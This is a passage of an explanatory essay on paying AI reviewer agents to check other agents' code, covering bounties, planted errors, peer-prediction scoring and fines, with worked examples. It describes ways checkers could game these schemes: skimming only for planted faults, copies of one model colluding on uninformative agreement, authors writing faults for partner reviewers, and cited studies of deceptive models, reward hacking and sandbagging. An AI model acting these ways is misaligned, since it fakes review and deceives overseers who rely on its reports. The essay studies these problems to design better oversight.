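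This can happen even if the checker doesn't announce its audit rate. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) analyses a long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, imperfectly rational offenders. An inspector that looks ahead does as well as if it could commit to an inspection rate. A single checker model that reviews work from many short-lived author agents is in a similar position. To get the same result, it would have to weigh future bounties against present ones, and it is not clear that current training produces this.

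As a precaution, the designer can give the checker a stake in correct work, which has to grow with the bounty, or set the audit rate instead of leaving it to the checker. If the designer has a random 30% of the work reviewed, the author agent in the example expects to lose 2.40 by cutting corners and gains only 2, so it works correctly whatever the checker would prefer. But the checker then has almost nothing to find in the work it receives, so the bounty gives it no reason to read carefully.

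### Planted errors

The designer can plant errors in some of the work and keep a record of them, so that a checker that reads carefully finds errors often enough for the rewards to justify the effort. With the six coding agents, the scheme would work as follows.

1. After the author agents submit their patches, the designer picks 5 in every 100 at random and inserts a fault into each.
2. It records the position of each fault and keeps the original patch where no reviewer can read it.
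3. Reviewers receive all the patches mixed together. Any fault, planted or real, earns the same bounty, but a report counts only if it identifies the fault.
4. After the reviews, the designer checks the reports against the record, pays the bounties, and restores the original version of every patch in which it planted a fault.

Requiring reviewers to identify the fault stops them from collecting every bounty by flagging every patch. The last step matters too, because sending the missed planted errors to the client would do more damage than the reviews prevent. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, 1% of all patches still contain one after review, and only 0.2% still contain a real fault.

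When 5% of patches have planted faults and 1% have real ones, a reviewer finds a fault in 4.8% of patches instead of 0.8%, and the bounty needed falls from 240 dollars to 40. The average payout per review stays at 1.92 dollars, because it still has to cover the same effort. The benefit is that payments are smaller and more frequent. A reviewer earns a bounty about once in 21 reviews instead of once in 125, and the chance of earning nothing in 100 reviews falls from 45% to less than 1%.

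This matters for an agent in training, which cannot learn from a reward it never receives. It also matters for an owner that dislikes risk. Such an owner values rare large prizes at less than their average payout, so the designer would have to pay more to compensate.

The bounty now never needs to exceed 50 dollars, because that amount per planted fault would cover the cost of reviewing even if there were no real faults. The designer can also pay only for planted faults, at 48 dollars each when 1% of patches have real faults. It can then settle every payment from its own record of planted faults, without having to establish whether any other reported fault is real. The reviewer cannot tell which faults earn a bounty, so it has reason to report them all.

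Yin and colleagues prove the general result for what they call sentinel tasks, on which the employer deliberately makes the AI's suggestion wrong. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and each corrected sentinel earns a bonus b, the person raises their effort until the extra chance of a bonus is no longer worth the extra work. This level of effort does not depend on the AI's natural error rate. In their simplest version, where effort e catches a share e of errors and costs the person e²/2, the best effort for a person indifferent to risk is ρ × b. A bonus of 16 on 5% of tasks produces an effort of 0.8 and costs the employer an average of 0.64 per task. To get the same effort at a 1% error rate by paying for correct answers, the employer would have to pay about 80 per task.

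They also tested the method on survey and protein data. It needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach a given statistical precision in the survey task, and about 70% less in the protein task. The workers were simulated and followed the payment model, so these are the savings to expect if workers respond as the theory assumes. The method still did better than the alternatives when simulated workers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected. None of these tests shows how people or AI checkers would behave.

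Planted errors are also useful to a designer that pays no bounties. The designer can count how many plants a reviewer misses, which nobody can do for real faults, and use that to estimate the reviewer's catch rate. The estimate could show whether a model that seems willing to review without pay is reading the work. Vaid's unpaid reviewer caught nearly every cheat, and plants would show how well such a reviewer does on subtler faults. Measuring the catch rate may be the main use of plants for an agent that reads about the bounty in its prompt, since Su found that a promised bonus made little difference to how well agents worked.

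### Forced errors in TrueBit

TrueBit is an early and very detailed design for planted errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed it as a market in which strangers do computing jobs for programs on Ethereum. A customer posts a task, an author (the Solver) computes the answer, and any number of checkers (the Verifiers) may recompute and challenge it. An earlier protocol by Jain and colleagues, who included Teutsch, assumed that at least some participants would be diligent enough to check solutions. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject that assumption as unrealistic in a large public system.

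This market has no trusted person to plant errors, so the Solver plants them at random. The Solver first commits to a correct answer and an incorrect one by publishing a hash of each, a short code that fixes the answer without revealing it. The network then produces a random number. This number and a secret number the Solver fixed beforehand together determine whether the Solver should plant an error, which happens about once in 1,000 tasks. Only the Solver knows the result. It submits one of its two answers, and the Verifiers must decide whether to challenge it before they learn the secret number.

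A Verifier that challenges a forced error wins a jackpot. The Solver must then reveal the correct answer, so the customer still receives what it paid for. The customer does not know the random number when it posts the task, and the Solver does not know it when it commits its answers, so neither can arrange for a forced error to occur on a task of its choosing.

Errors this rare require very large prizes. A jackpot has to pay for about 1,000 checks, or 2,000 dollars if each check costs 2 dollars and never misses an error. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the jackpots' attraction the system's "Achilles' heel" because people will look for ways to win them without checking. For example, a Verifier might challenge the same error under several names. TrueBit therefore reduces the prize per challenger as the number of challengers grows. One challenger receives the full amount, two receive half each,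 and three receive a quarter each.

But that rule lets an attacker who finds a forced error challenge it a hundred times and destroy the jackpot for everyone. Honest Verifiers may then leave, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. The proposed defence is for Verifiers to choose tasks at random and stay as long as their average income justifies it. With an average of five honest Verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks any particular answer is above 99%.

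Paying for that many Verifiers is expensive, even though one careful Verifier per task would be enough. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. They add that Verifiers may need higher pay than Solvers for the same computing because their income is irregular.

The designer of the six coding agents could avoid most of this expense by assigning one reviewer to each patch, keeping the record directly, and planting faults in 5% of patches instead of 0.1%. TrueBit has to accept anonymous participants, who can each pose as several people, and much of its cost comes from defending against this. A marketplace in which different firms' agents review each other's work would face some of the same attacks.

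### Plants that checkers can recognise

A planted error encourages careful reading only if the checker has to read carefully to find it. Suppose half of the plants in the running example are obvious at a glance. The reviewer collects the bounty on those and then has less reason to read the remaining patches, where faults are now rarer. The bounty needed to make a full review of those patches worthwhile rises from 40 dollars to about 67. If every plant is obvious, the required bounty returns to roughly 240 dollars.

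Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of making planted errors. The employer can alter the AI's answer, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave recognisable traces. Or it can reuse real mistakes that someone has already corrected, which look natural but are limited in supply. Mixing the two helps with both problems. For the six agents, the second method would mean taking faults that clients had reported in the past and putting them into new patches.

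They also argue that sentinels don't have to be perfectly disguised. A worker who is unsure whether a task is a sentinel still has some reason to check it, and the scheme fails only when the worker can identify every sentinel in advance. In a simulation where workers thought sentinels were 20% less likely than they were, the method lost some precision but still beat the alternatives. Disguise also matters less when finding an error takes much more effort than fixing it, as in proofreading. A planted typing error may be easier to correct than a natural mistake, but the reader still has to read the text to find it.

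The severity of a planted error has to be chosen carefully. Yin and colleagues note that a diligent worker may reasonably accept an answer in which a number has been changed very slightly, and will immediately see a very large change. The same is true of code. A change that breaks nothing is not a fault, so a reviewer that passes it has done nothing wrong.

This reassurance is less certain to extend to AI checkers. The workers' suspicion was fixed in the simulation, but a model in training may see thousands of planted errors and be rewarded for each one it finds. That is nearly ideal practice for recognising whatever the planted errors have in common, which could be a habit of style if one language model writes them all. Reused mistakes have a different weakness, because the checker may already have been trained on the original code and its correction.

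### Checkers that look only for plants

A reviewer may also learn to find only the kinds of fault that the designer plants. Suppose a quick scan costs $0.50 and catches 80% of the planted faults but only 10% of the real ones. With a $40 bounty, the reviewer earns about $1.65 on average from the scan, a profit of $1.15, while a full review only breaks even.

A moderately larger bounty will not fix this. The full review costs 1.50 dollars more than the scan, and its only gain is the extra real faults it finds, which turn up in 0.7% of patches. The reviewer would prefer the full review only if the bounty on real faults exceeded about 204 dollars, and a bounty that large would remove most of the advantage of planting faults.

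The designer can reduce the problem by planting faults that resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty, and by changing the mix as new kinds appear. Yin and colleagues allow larger bonuses or more frequent sentinels for harder tasks, which would help when some faults take longer to find. But the designer can only plant faults it knows about or can imagine. For other faults, the reviewer's incentive still has to come from the bounty on real ones. It is therefore better to pay for both real and planted faults than for planted ones alone, and to compare how well the reviewer finds planted faults with how many real faults later turn up in the patches it passed.

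A designer can also use an attention challenge, which tests whether the checker read the work without the need to plant errors. The designer asks for something the checker can supply only by doing the work, such as the patch's output on an input chosen afterwards. This takes little effort and shows that the checker ran or read the patch, but not that it considered whether the output is right.

### What plants cost, and who pays for them

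Planting an error is often cheap. If inserting a fault and restoring the patch costs 1 dollar, planting faults in 5% of patches adds an average of 0.05 dollars per patch. The cost is higher in data labelling, because a sentinel task takes a worker's time and produces no new label. More sentinels bring out more effort but leave fewer useful labels, so Yin and colleagues calculate the best rate of planting. With a base payment of 1 per task, a bonus of 8 and a negligible cost for making the sentinels, the best rate is about 11% of tasks.

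A planted fault sits in a patch that an author agent submitted, so a careless designer might penalize that agent for it. The designer has to use the record of planted faults when setting the author agents' rewards as well as the reviewers', or training will punish the author agents for faults they did not write. TrueBit deals with this by paying the Solver a share of the jackpot when its error was forced.

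A large bounty can also tempt an author agent to write faults on purpose for a partner reviewer to find. Smaller bounties make this collusion less attractive, which is another advantage of planting errors. TrueBit discourages it by requiring the Solver to put down a deposit larger than anything a partner could win by exposing an unforced error.

Planting faults does not make a review worth more to the group. At a 1% fault rate, a review costs 2 dollars and prevents an average of 0.48 dollars of damage, with or without planted faults. Planting lets the designer get careful reviews at a predictable price, but the designer still has to decide how many to buy. If one patch in ten is reviewed, the designer should plant faults in 5% of the patches sent for review and in none of the others, because a fault in an unreviewed patch costs money without motivating any reviewer.

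## Paying checkers by comparing their reports

Bounties and planted errors work only if someone can establish the truth, which is not always possible. For example, when a reviewer judges whether a patch will be hard to maintain, the designer may have no correct answer to compare that judgment with.

Peer scoring, also called peer prediction, pays a checker by how its report relates to other checkers' reports, without anyone needing to know the truth. Researchers developed it for people who rate restaurants, label images or grade each other's coursework. It assumes that two checkers who read the same work will tend to notice the same things, so their reports will be related in a way that guesses are not.

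### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. In the running example, one patch in ten is faulty and a careful review catches 80% of faults. Suppose reviewers miss faults independently and never raise a false alarm. Two careful reviewers then give the same verdict on 96.8% of patches. If one of them stops reading and calls every patch sound, they match on only 92%. If a reviewer expects its partner to read carefully, 42 dollars per match is just enough to make its own 2-dollar review worthwhile.

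But if both reviewers call every patch sound, their reports always match. Each then earns 42 dollars per patch without reading it, compared with about 39 dollars after costs when both read. Neither gains by starting to read alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on the work.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a subtler payment in 2005. The designer uses the first reviewer's report to predict the second's, and pays the first reviewer according to the prediction's accuracy. In the running example, a report of a fault implies an 80% chance that the second reviewer also found one, while a verdict of "sound" implies a chance below 2%. A reviewer that misreports what it saw makes the prediction worse and earns less on average. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits this as the first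 scheme in which lying earns strictly less than honesty when the others are honest, with no need to verify anything.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the designer must know in advance how the reviewers' observations are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this requirement by asking each agent for its own answer and a forecast of how the others will answer. However, its guarantee holds only when a very large number of agents answer the same question, so it doesn't cover a patch with two reviewers.

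Honest reporting is an equilibrium in Miller's scheme, but another equilibrium may pay more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two agents each give a yes-or-no report on a single task, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

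The way out is to compare reports on several tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward two agents for agreeing on the same task and deduct the agreement expected from how often each gives each answer. In its simplest form, the scheme uses three patches. Both reviewers receive the first, only reviewer A receives the second, and only reviewer B receives the third. Each is then paid

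β × (match on the shared patch − match between A's verdict on the second and B's verdict on the third),

where a match counts as 1, a mismatch as 0, and β is an amount of money. The reviewers must not know which patch they share.

| What the two reviewers do | Match on the same patch | Match on different patches | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 96.8% | 85.3% | 0.115 |
| One reads, the other always says "sound" | 92% | 92% | 0 |
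| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Checkers who agree blindly now earn nothing, because their reports match as often on different patches as on the same one. Checkers who guess at random also score zero on average, even if they report faults at the right rate.

This matters because honesty and effort are separate requirements. The usual condition for honesty, which *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) writes as a single inequality, is that an agent earns more on average by reporting what it observed than by reporting anything else, provided the others are truthful. It applies to an agent that has already looked. To reward looking as well, the score for careful reading must exceed the score for not reading by enough to cover the cost. With fault rate p, catch rate d and review cost c, the condition is

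β × 2d²p(1 − p) > c.

In the running example, β has to exceed about 17.40 dollars. At that value, if both reviewers read, they earn about 2 dollars per review on average, although the payment for a single review can be 17.40, zero or −17.40 dollars. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant to every score if payments cannot be negative. That would raise the average payment to more than 19 dollars per review.

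A second review also costs 2 dollars but saves the group only 0.96 dollars, by raising the share of faults caught from 80% to 96%. The designer would therefore send only a sample of patches to two reviewers. If one patch in ten gets a second reviewer, only 20 of every 110 reviews can be scored, so β must rise to about 95.50 dollars.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needs a change when there are more than two possible verdicts. Suppose reviewers grade patches from one to five. Two careful reviewers often give neighbouring grades, so they could earn more by agreeing to report "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

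Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, counts two reports as matching if one makes the other more likely than usual. A "one" and a "two" then already match, so the reviewers gain nothing by merging them. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and that any strategy in which an agent ignores the work pays less. They call this property informed truthfulness. The designer only needs to know which pairs of reports tend to occur together, and can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks.

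The scheme may not make reviewers report every detail. If two verdicts are related to the other reviewer's verdicts in the same way, a reviewer can swap them without losing anything. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates that honesty is strictly best when no two verdicts share the same pattern of correlations. This defect is minor for a designer worried about unread patches, since the reviewer still has to read the patch to earn anything.

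### Outweighing an agent's own preferences

These schemes assume that agents care only about the payment. A reviewer trained to please author agents might prefer to approve their work regardless of how that affects its own score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how peer scoring can overcome such preferences, at least in theory.

In one example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and each of two agents has a private type, H or L, that depends on the state. In the first state, both agents are type H. In the second, one is H and the other L, with either assignment equally likely. A type-H agent therefore believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, while a type-L agent is certain that the other is H.

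Each agent reports its type, which implies a probability for each of the other agent's two possible reports. The agent's score is twice the probability of the report the other agent actually makes, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. A report of H implies a probability of 2/3 that the other agent reports H and 1/3 that it doesn't. If the other agent also reports H, the score is 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

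| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a type-H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. A type-L agent expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Either type loses 2/9 on average by lying.

The agents then choose between a high and a low action. Each prefers the high action, but the human wants both to take it only when both are type H. The payment rule cancels this preference by subtracting what an agent of the reported type would gain from the intended action. It also imposes an unlimited penalty on any other action. In practice, the designer could block the other actions instead.

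In general, an agent might still gain by claiming to be a type with different preferences, because the rule would subtract the wrong amount. To prevent this, the designer multiplies the score by a large factor, Λ. If a lie can gain an agent at most M and lowers its unscaled score by at least δ, honesty is best whenever Λ is at least M/δ. With the 2/9 loss in the example, a factor of 45 would offset a private gain of up to 10. Proposition 7 of the paper extends this to any finite set of types and any rule that assigns actions the agents can carry out.

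The scaling is plausible for AI agents because a designer can multiply a training signal without spending more, whereas a marketplace would have to pay larger fees. But the designer needs to know a lot, including what each type of agent wants and what each type believes about the others. Two types with the same beliefs would also receive the same scores, so no scaling factor could separate them. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and suggest looking for rules that depend less on these details.

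The example also assumes that agents know their types from the start. Suppose an agent had to spend 2 dollars to learn its type, as a reviewer does to learn whether a patch is sound. An agent that didn't look would report H and expect a score of 11/18, while one that looked and reported truthfully would expect 2/3. Looking would add only 1/18 to the expected score, so the scaling factor would have to be at least 36 to cover the 2 dollars.

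Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, they score 1 and 1/9, and either would score lower by switching, yet the human learns nothing from their reports. Proposition 7 shows that honest behaviour can be an equilibrium, but the designer still has to get the agents to settle on it.

### When errors are very rare

The verifier's dilemma still applies to peer scoring. Two reviewers that call nearly every patch sound have little opportunity to show that they read anything. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, β must rise from about $17 at a 10% fault rate to $158 at 1% and $1,564 at 0.1%. They note that the average score approaches zero as one answer becomes certain, so a fixed β works only if there is a known limit on how rare the other answer can be.

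Many other peer-scoring schemes use logarithms, which makes rare errors even harder to handle. A logarithmic score depends on how much more likely one report makes the other. In the running example, a fault report makes a second fault report 1/p times as likely as usual. Two matching fault reports therefore score the natural logarithm of 1/p, which is 4.6 when one patch in a hundred is faulty and 13.8 when one in a million is. This score grows without limit as faults become rarer, but checkers earn it so seldom that their average score still falls towards zero. It also depends on the fault rate, which nobody can estimate well from so few faults.

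In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) identify this problem and solve it by combining peer scoring with planted errors. They designed their scheme for blockchains, where no trusted party can keep the record of planted errors or judge the reports. The system plants errors at a publicly known rate, and several checkers examine the same work. A fixed table sets each checker's pay based on its own report and another checker's. The planted errors keep the fault rate away from zero, so setting the table doesn't require an accurate estimate of how often real cheating occurs.

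The payment table must meet three conditions, assuming the other checkers are honest. A checker that does the work and reports what it saw must make a profit, whatever it saw. One that does the work but misreports must lose money, and so must one that reports without looking. Each condition is a linear inequality in the payments, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a suitable table. Zhao and colleagues prove that one exists under mild assumptions, mainly that checkers never mistake honest work for cheating and that different observations lead to sufficiently different expectations about the other checker.

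For the six coding agents, with faults planted in 5% of patches and only two possible verdicts, the following payments would satisfy the conditions.

| Own verdict | Other reviewer says "sound" | Other reviewer reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | $3 | −$75 |
| Fault | −$1 | $3 |

If its partner reads carefully, a reviewer that also reads earns about 2.34 dollars on average and spends 2 dollars. A reviewer that always says "sound" loses 0.12 dollars per patch, because the occasional 75-dollar penalty outweighs the small payments. The table still works if another 1% of patches have real faults, and the designer doesn't have to know that figure. An honest verdict of "sound" stops covering the cost of the review only when more than about 2.5% of patches have real faults.

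But if both reviewers always say "sound", each earns 3 dollars without reading the work. Each condition assumes that a reviewer's partners are honest, so the scheme keeps one reviewer from skipping the work alone, but not a whole group.

Zhao and colleagues allow for some dishonest checkers. When many checkers examine the same work and each is paid its average score against all the others, honesty remains worthwhile as long as the dishonest fraction is small enough. The guarantee depends on how large the profit margins are relative to the largest payment. With the payments in the table above, tolerating one malicious reviewer would require about 1,250 other reviewers of the same patch. Better-chosen payments could reduce this to about 125, still far too many for a group of six. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the scheme may tolerate more dishonest checkers in practice.

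The protection against collusion is also limited, since it covers colluders that coordinate their reports but not those that share what they saw. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who do this would have an incentive to give the same report even when they had seen different things.

### Peer scoring with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer scoring on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert's estimates supply the beliefs that Bergemann and colleagues assume the designer already knows.

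In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a judge model rate the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

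Peer scoring could also tell honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer scoring worked well when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally improved as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies heavily on another participant's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the deceiver's score. A strong expert can work out the answer itself, so another participant's answer adds little.

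The results were uneven, however. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest participant outscored its deceptive copy on between 44% and 81% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics, biology and physics (0.75 to 0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). This is discouraging for questions of taste or judgement, where a designer is least likely to have another basis for paying checkers. Code review may be closer to mathematics, but Qiu and colleagues do not report a separate result for it.

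The experiment also differs from paying for reviews in two ways. The participants answered questions, and nobody measured whether the payment made them work harder. The model was trained offline, on a fixed set of scored answers, so it could not try new answers and discover which ones exploited the score. A reviewer that trains against the score for longer might learn to do that.

Two reviewers could exploit the scheme by submitting the same stock paragraph about every patch, which lets the expert easily predict one report from the other. In theory this earns nothing, because an expert with information about the reviewers' habits would predict the paragraph without seeing the other report. A small expert without that information might fail to predict it each time and reward both reviewers for the repetition. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme avoids this by measuring the reviewers' habits on other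 tasks.

### When the checkers are copies of one model

The mathematics treats agreement between two checkers as evidence that both read the work. That evidence is much weaker if they are copies of one model, because copies may notice and miss the same things. Suppose two copies each catch 80% of faults, but always the same 80%. Together they still catch only 80%, while two independent checkers would catch 96%. Yet because the copies never disagree, their average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme is 0.147, compared with 0.115 for the independent pair, so the designer pays about 28% more for a less useful pair of reviews.

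Copies could also agree on something that has nothing to do with faults. If both reviewers report a fault in every patch that is longer than average, and half the patches are, their reports always match on the same patch but only half the time on different ones. Their average score is 0.5, more than four times the score for careful reading. With β at 17.40 dollars, each earns about 8.70 dollars per patch for checking its length. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees cover only strategies based on the signal the designer had in mind, and that agents may do better by coordinating on another one. They credit this point to a 2016 paper by Gao and co-authors.

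People would have to agree on such a rule with each other, which is difficult when reviewers are anonymous. Copies of a model might follow the same rule without communicating. Training adds to this concern because an equilibrium only means that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, and if both reviewers share weights, each training update changes both. A habit that increases their reward only when both have it could therefore spread.

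The obvious remedy is to use different models. To test whether their method merely rewards similarity, Qiu and colleagues mixed participants from three model families (Mistral, Llama and Gemma), with equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions. Weak experts could still tell the honest participants from the deceptive ones. This is good evidence that the score measures more than similarity within a model family, though models from different developers may miss the same faults if they learned from similar code.

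Mixing models does not help if most of them are deceptive. Qiu and colleagues tested four Llama participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert and found that deceptive participants outscored honest ones once half the group was deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert usually still favoured the honest participants, but its results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. The paper's theorems do not cover collusion.

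The designer can also include some checkers trusted to read carefully. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a small chance of being paired with a trusted agent essentially eliminates the uninformative equilibria, and the designer need not know which agent it is. In the running example, if one partner in ten is trustworthy, a β of about $174 makes reading worthwhile even when everyone else calls every patch sound. Trusted checkers help much less against the rule about long patches, because a reviewer who follows it is paid well whenever the partner does too. However large β was, more than 80% of partners would have to be trusted readers before a reviewer did better by reading.

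Gao and co-authors suggest checking a random share of reports against the truth instead. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this very wasteful at the scale needed, whether the designer checks reports itself or inserts tasks with known answers. Their objection is weaker for the six coding agents, because a planted fault is easy to insert and sits in a real patch, so the same review can find real faults too. Adding peer scoring may do harm where such checks are possible. A reviewer whose partner calls every patch sound will read if checks against the truth make reading worth 2 dollars more than not reading. If the designer adds peer scoring and the partner flags long patches, the checks must make reading worth about 10.70 dollars more, because a reviewer who reads gives up 8.70 dollars in peer payments. For the six coding agents, it would be safer to pay directly for planted and confirmed faults,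 and to keep peer scoring for judgements such as maintainability, with small payments and reviewers from different model families.

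## Penalties for skipped and false checks

Bounties and peer scoring add to a checker's income, but the designer can also impose penalties. The designer re-checks a sample of the work, and a checker that passed a fault forfeits a deposit, loses part of its reward or gets less work in future.

Suppose the designer re-checks 20% of reviews in the running example, and a re-check finds every fault the reviewer missed. The designer can't see whether the reviewer read the patch, so the fine must be for missed faults. A reviewer that approves everything unread passes a fault in 10% of patches, while a careful reviewer does so in 2%. Reading therefore lowers the chance of a fine by 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 percentage points. Reading costs the reviewer 1.20 dollars after its share of the benefit, so the fine must exceed 1.20 / 0.016 = 75 dollars to make reading worthwhile.

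Careful reviewers pay this fine too, because they miss 20% of faults. It costs them 0.20 × 2% × 75 = 0.30 dollars per review on average, on top of the 1.20. An owner that can refuse the work will want a fee of at least 1.50 dollars per review. The designer gets 0.30 back in fines, so its net payment is 1.20, the same as with a bounty, but it must also pay for the re-checks. If a re-check this thorough costs 6 dollars, the sampling adds 1.20 dollars per patch and saves 0.24 by stopping faults before delivery.

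The required fine is the required bounty divided by the re-check rate. At a 1% fault rate, the fine rises to 1,200 dollars, so the verifier's dilemma applies to fines as well. The designer can also re-check less and fine more. With 1% of reviews re-checked and the original fault rate, the fine must exceed 1,500 dollars, and the re-checks cost only 0.06 dollars per patch. The careful reviewer still loses 0.30 dollars per review on average, but the loss comes as one very large fine about every 5,000 reviews. In a marketplace, the reviewer's owner would need to put down a deposit of that size, since a fine does little to deter an owner who can't pay it or can walk away from it.

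### Records of the work

The fine is large because a missed fault is poor evidence that the reviewer skipped the work. Suppose each reviewer has to save a record, such as its test output, that lets a re-check establish whether it did the review. The fine for a missing record then only has to exceed 1.20 / 0.20 = 6 dollars, and careful reviewers never pay it. A fine of 10 dollars is enough however rare faults become, because a 20% chance of losing 10 dollars covers the full cost of a review.

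Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, use this approach in a network where strangers run AI models and publish the results. Their version of the attention challenge works as follows. Before revealing a result, the submitter publishes a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each checker then hashes the result with its own address and must respond publicly if the number falls below a threshold. Only a checker that has computed the result knows whether it has to respond, and one that wrongly stays silent pays a fine. Checking is worthwhile if

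chance of having to respond × fine > cost of checking,

whether or not anyone cheats. In their example, a check costs a tenth of a cent, a checker has to respond 0.1% of the time, and the deposit is 1 dollar. This is exactly the break-even point, so the deposit would have to be slightly larger. The challenge adds about 0.2 cents to each request.

*VeriLLM* (2025) has a similar defence against the "lazy verifier". The checker must commit to a digest of its computation before it learns which parts it will have to reveal. Checks also look the same as ordinary jobs, so a checker can't do less work only on the checks. *Looking for Attention* (2025) builds similar random tests into the routine updates of a blockchain system.

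All three schemes cover checks that repeat a fixed computation, where every careful checker gets the same numbers. Code review is different because two careful reviewers will write different notes, and a language model can produce plausible notes without reviewing the code carefully. A record lowers the fine only if faking it takes about as much effort as doing the work. Test output may meet that standard, unlike a paragraph praising the patch.

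### False alarms

A reviewer fined only for missed faults can avoid the fine by flagging every patch without reading any of them, and a reviewer fined only for false alarms can avoid it by never flagging anything.

The table shows the reviewer's average cost per patch, including its effort, its fines and its one-sixth share of any damage. The designer again re-checks 20% of approvals, and the reviewer pays a fine of 100 dollars for each missed fault the designer finds. The designer also thoroughly re-checks every flagged patch, so it finds every false alarm, and the reviewer pays a fine of 5 dollars for each.

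| What the reviewer does | Fine for missed faults only | Fine for false alarms only | Both fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | $2.60 | $2.20 | $2.60 |
| Approves everything unread | $3.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Flags everything unread | $0.00 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

Careful reading is the cheapest choice only when both fines apply.

The fines also determine how likely a fault must be before a reviewer flags a patch. A missed fault costs the reviewer 30 dollars on average (a 20% chance of the fine, plus 10 dollars of damage) and a false alarm costs it 5, so it does best to flag a patch when the chance of a fault is above 5/35, or about 14%. With a 50-dollar fine for false alarms, that threshold would rise to 62%. The group benefits from a flag whenever the chance is above 10%, because a re-check costs 6 dollars and a fault costs 60. A false-alarm fine of 3.33 dollars would give the reviewer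 a 10% threshold too.

*TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying neural network outputs, requires both the author of an output and its challenger to put down deposits, and the loser of a dispute forfeits its deposit. Challengers should then profit from exposing fraud and lose money on baseless challenges.

The choice of which verdicts to re-check also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) simulates an agent that reports how much each factor influenced an answer. When the rule audited factors in proportion to their reported influence, the agent's best strategy was to hide 36.9% of them. The agent reported everything truthfully when audits did not depend on its report, and a mixed rule with a 10% random minimum recovered about 98% truthful reporting. Language models shifted in the same direction when they saw an explicit table of rewards, but much less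 without one.

Auditing some reports more often than others can still be sensible. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal that sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. The scheme in the table re-checks all flags but only a fifth of approvals, and the larger fine for missed faults makes up for the difference. A larger fine works only if the designer re-checks some approvals.

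Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms when five current models audited logs of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had already labelled the logs for misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging cases came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, so spontaneous cases may look different. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but produce too many false alarms for jobs where nearly every case has to be caught.

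When faults are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate makes most flags false. Among 1,000 patches with a 10% fault rate, an auditor that catches 80% of faults raises 80 real flags and 45 false ones. At a 1% fault rate, it raises 8 real flags and about 50 false ones, so about six in seven re-checks are wasted. An honest reviewer with the same false-alarm rate would also lose about 0.23 dollars per review to the 5-dollar fine at the 10% fault rate, and the designer would have to raise its fee by that amount.

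### Who checks the re-checkers

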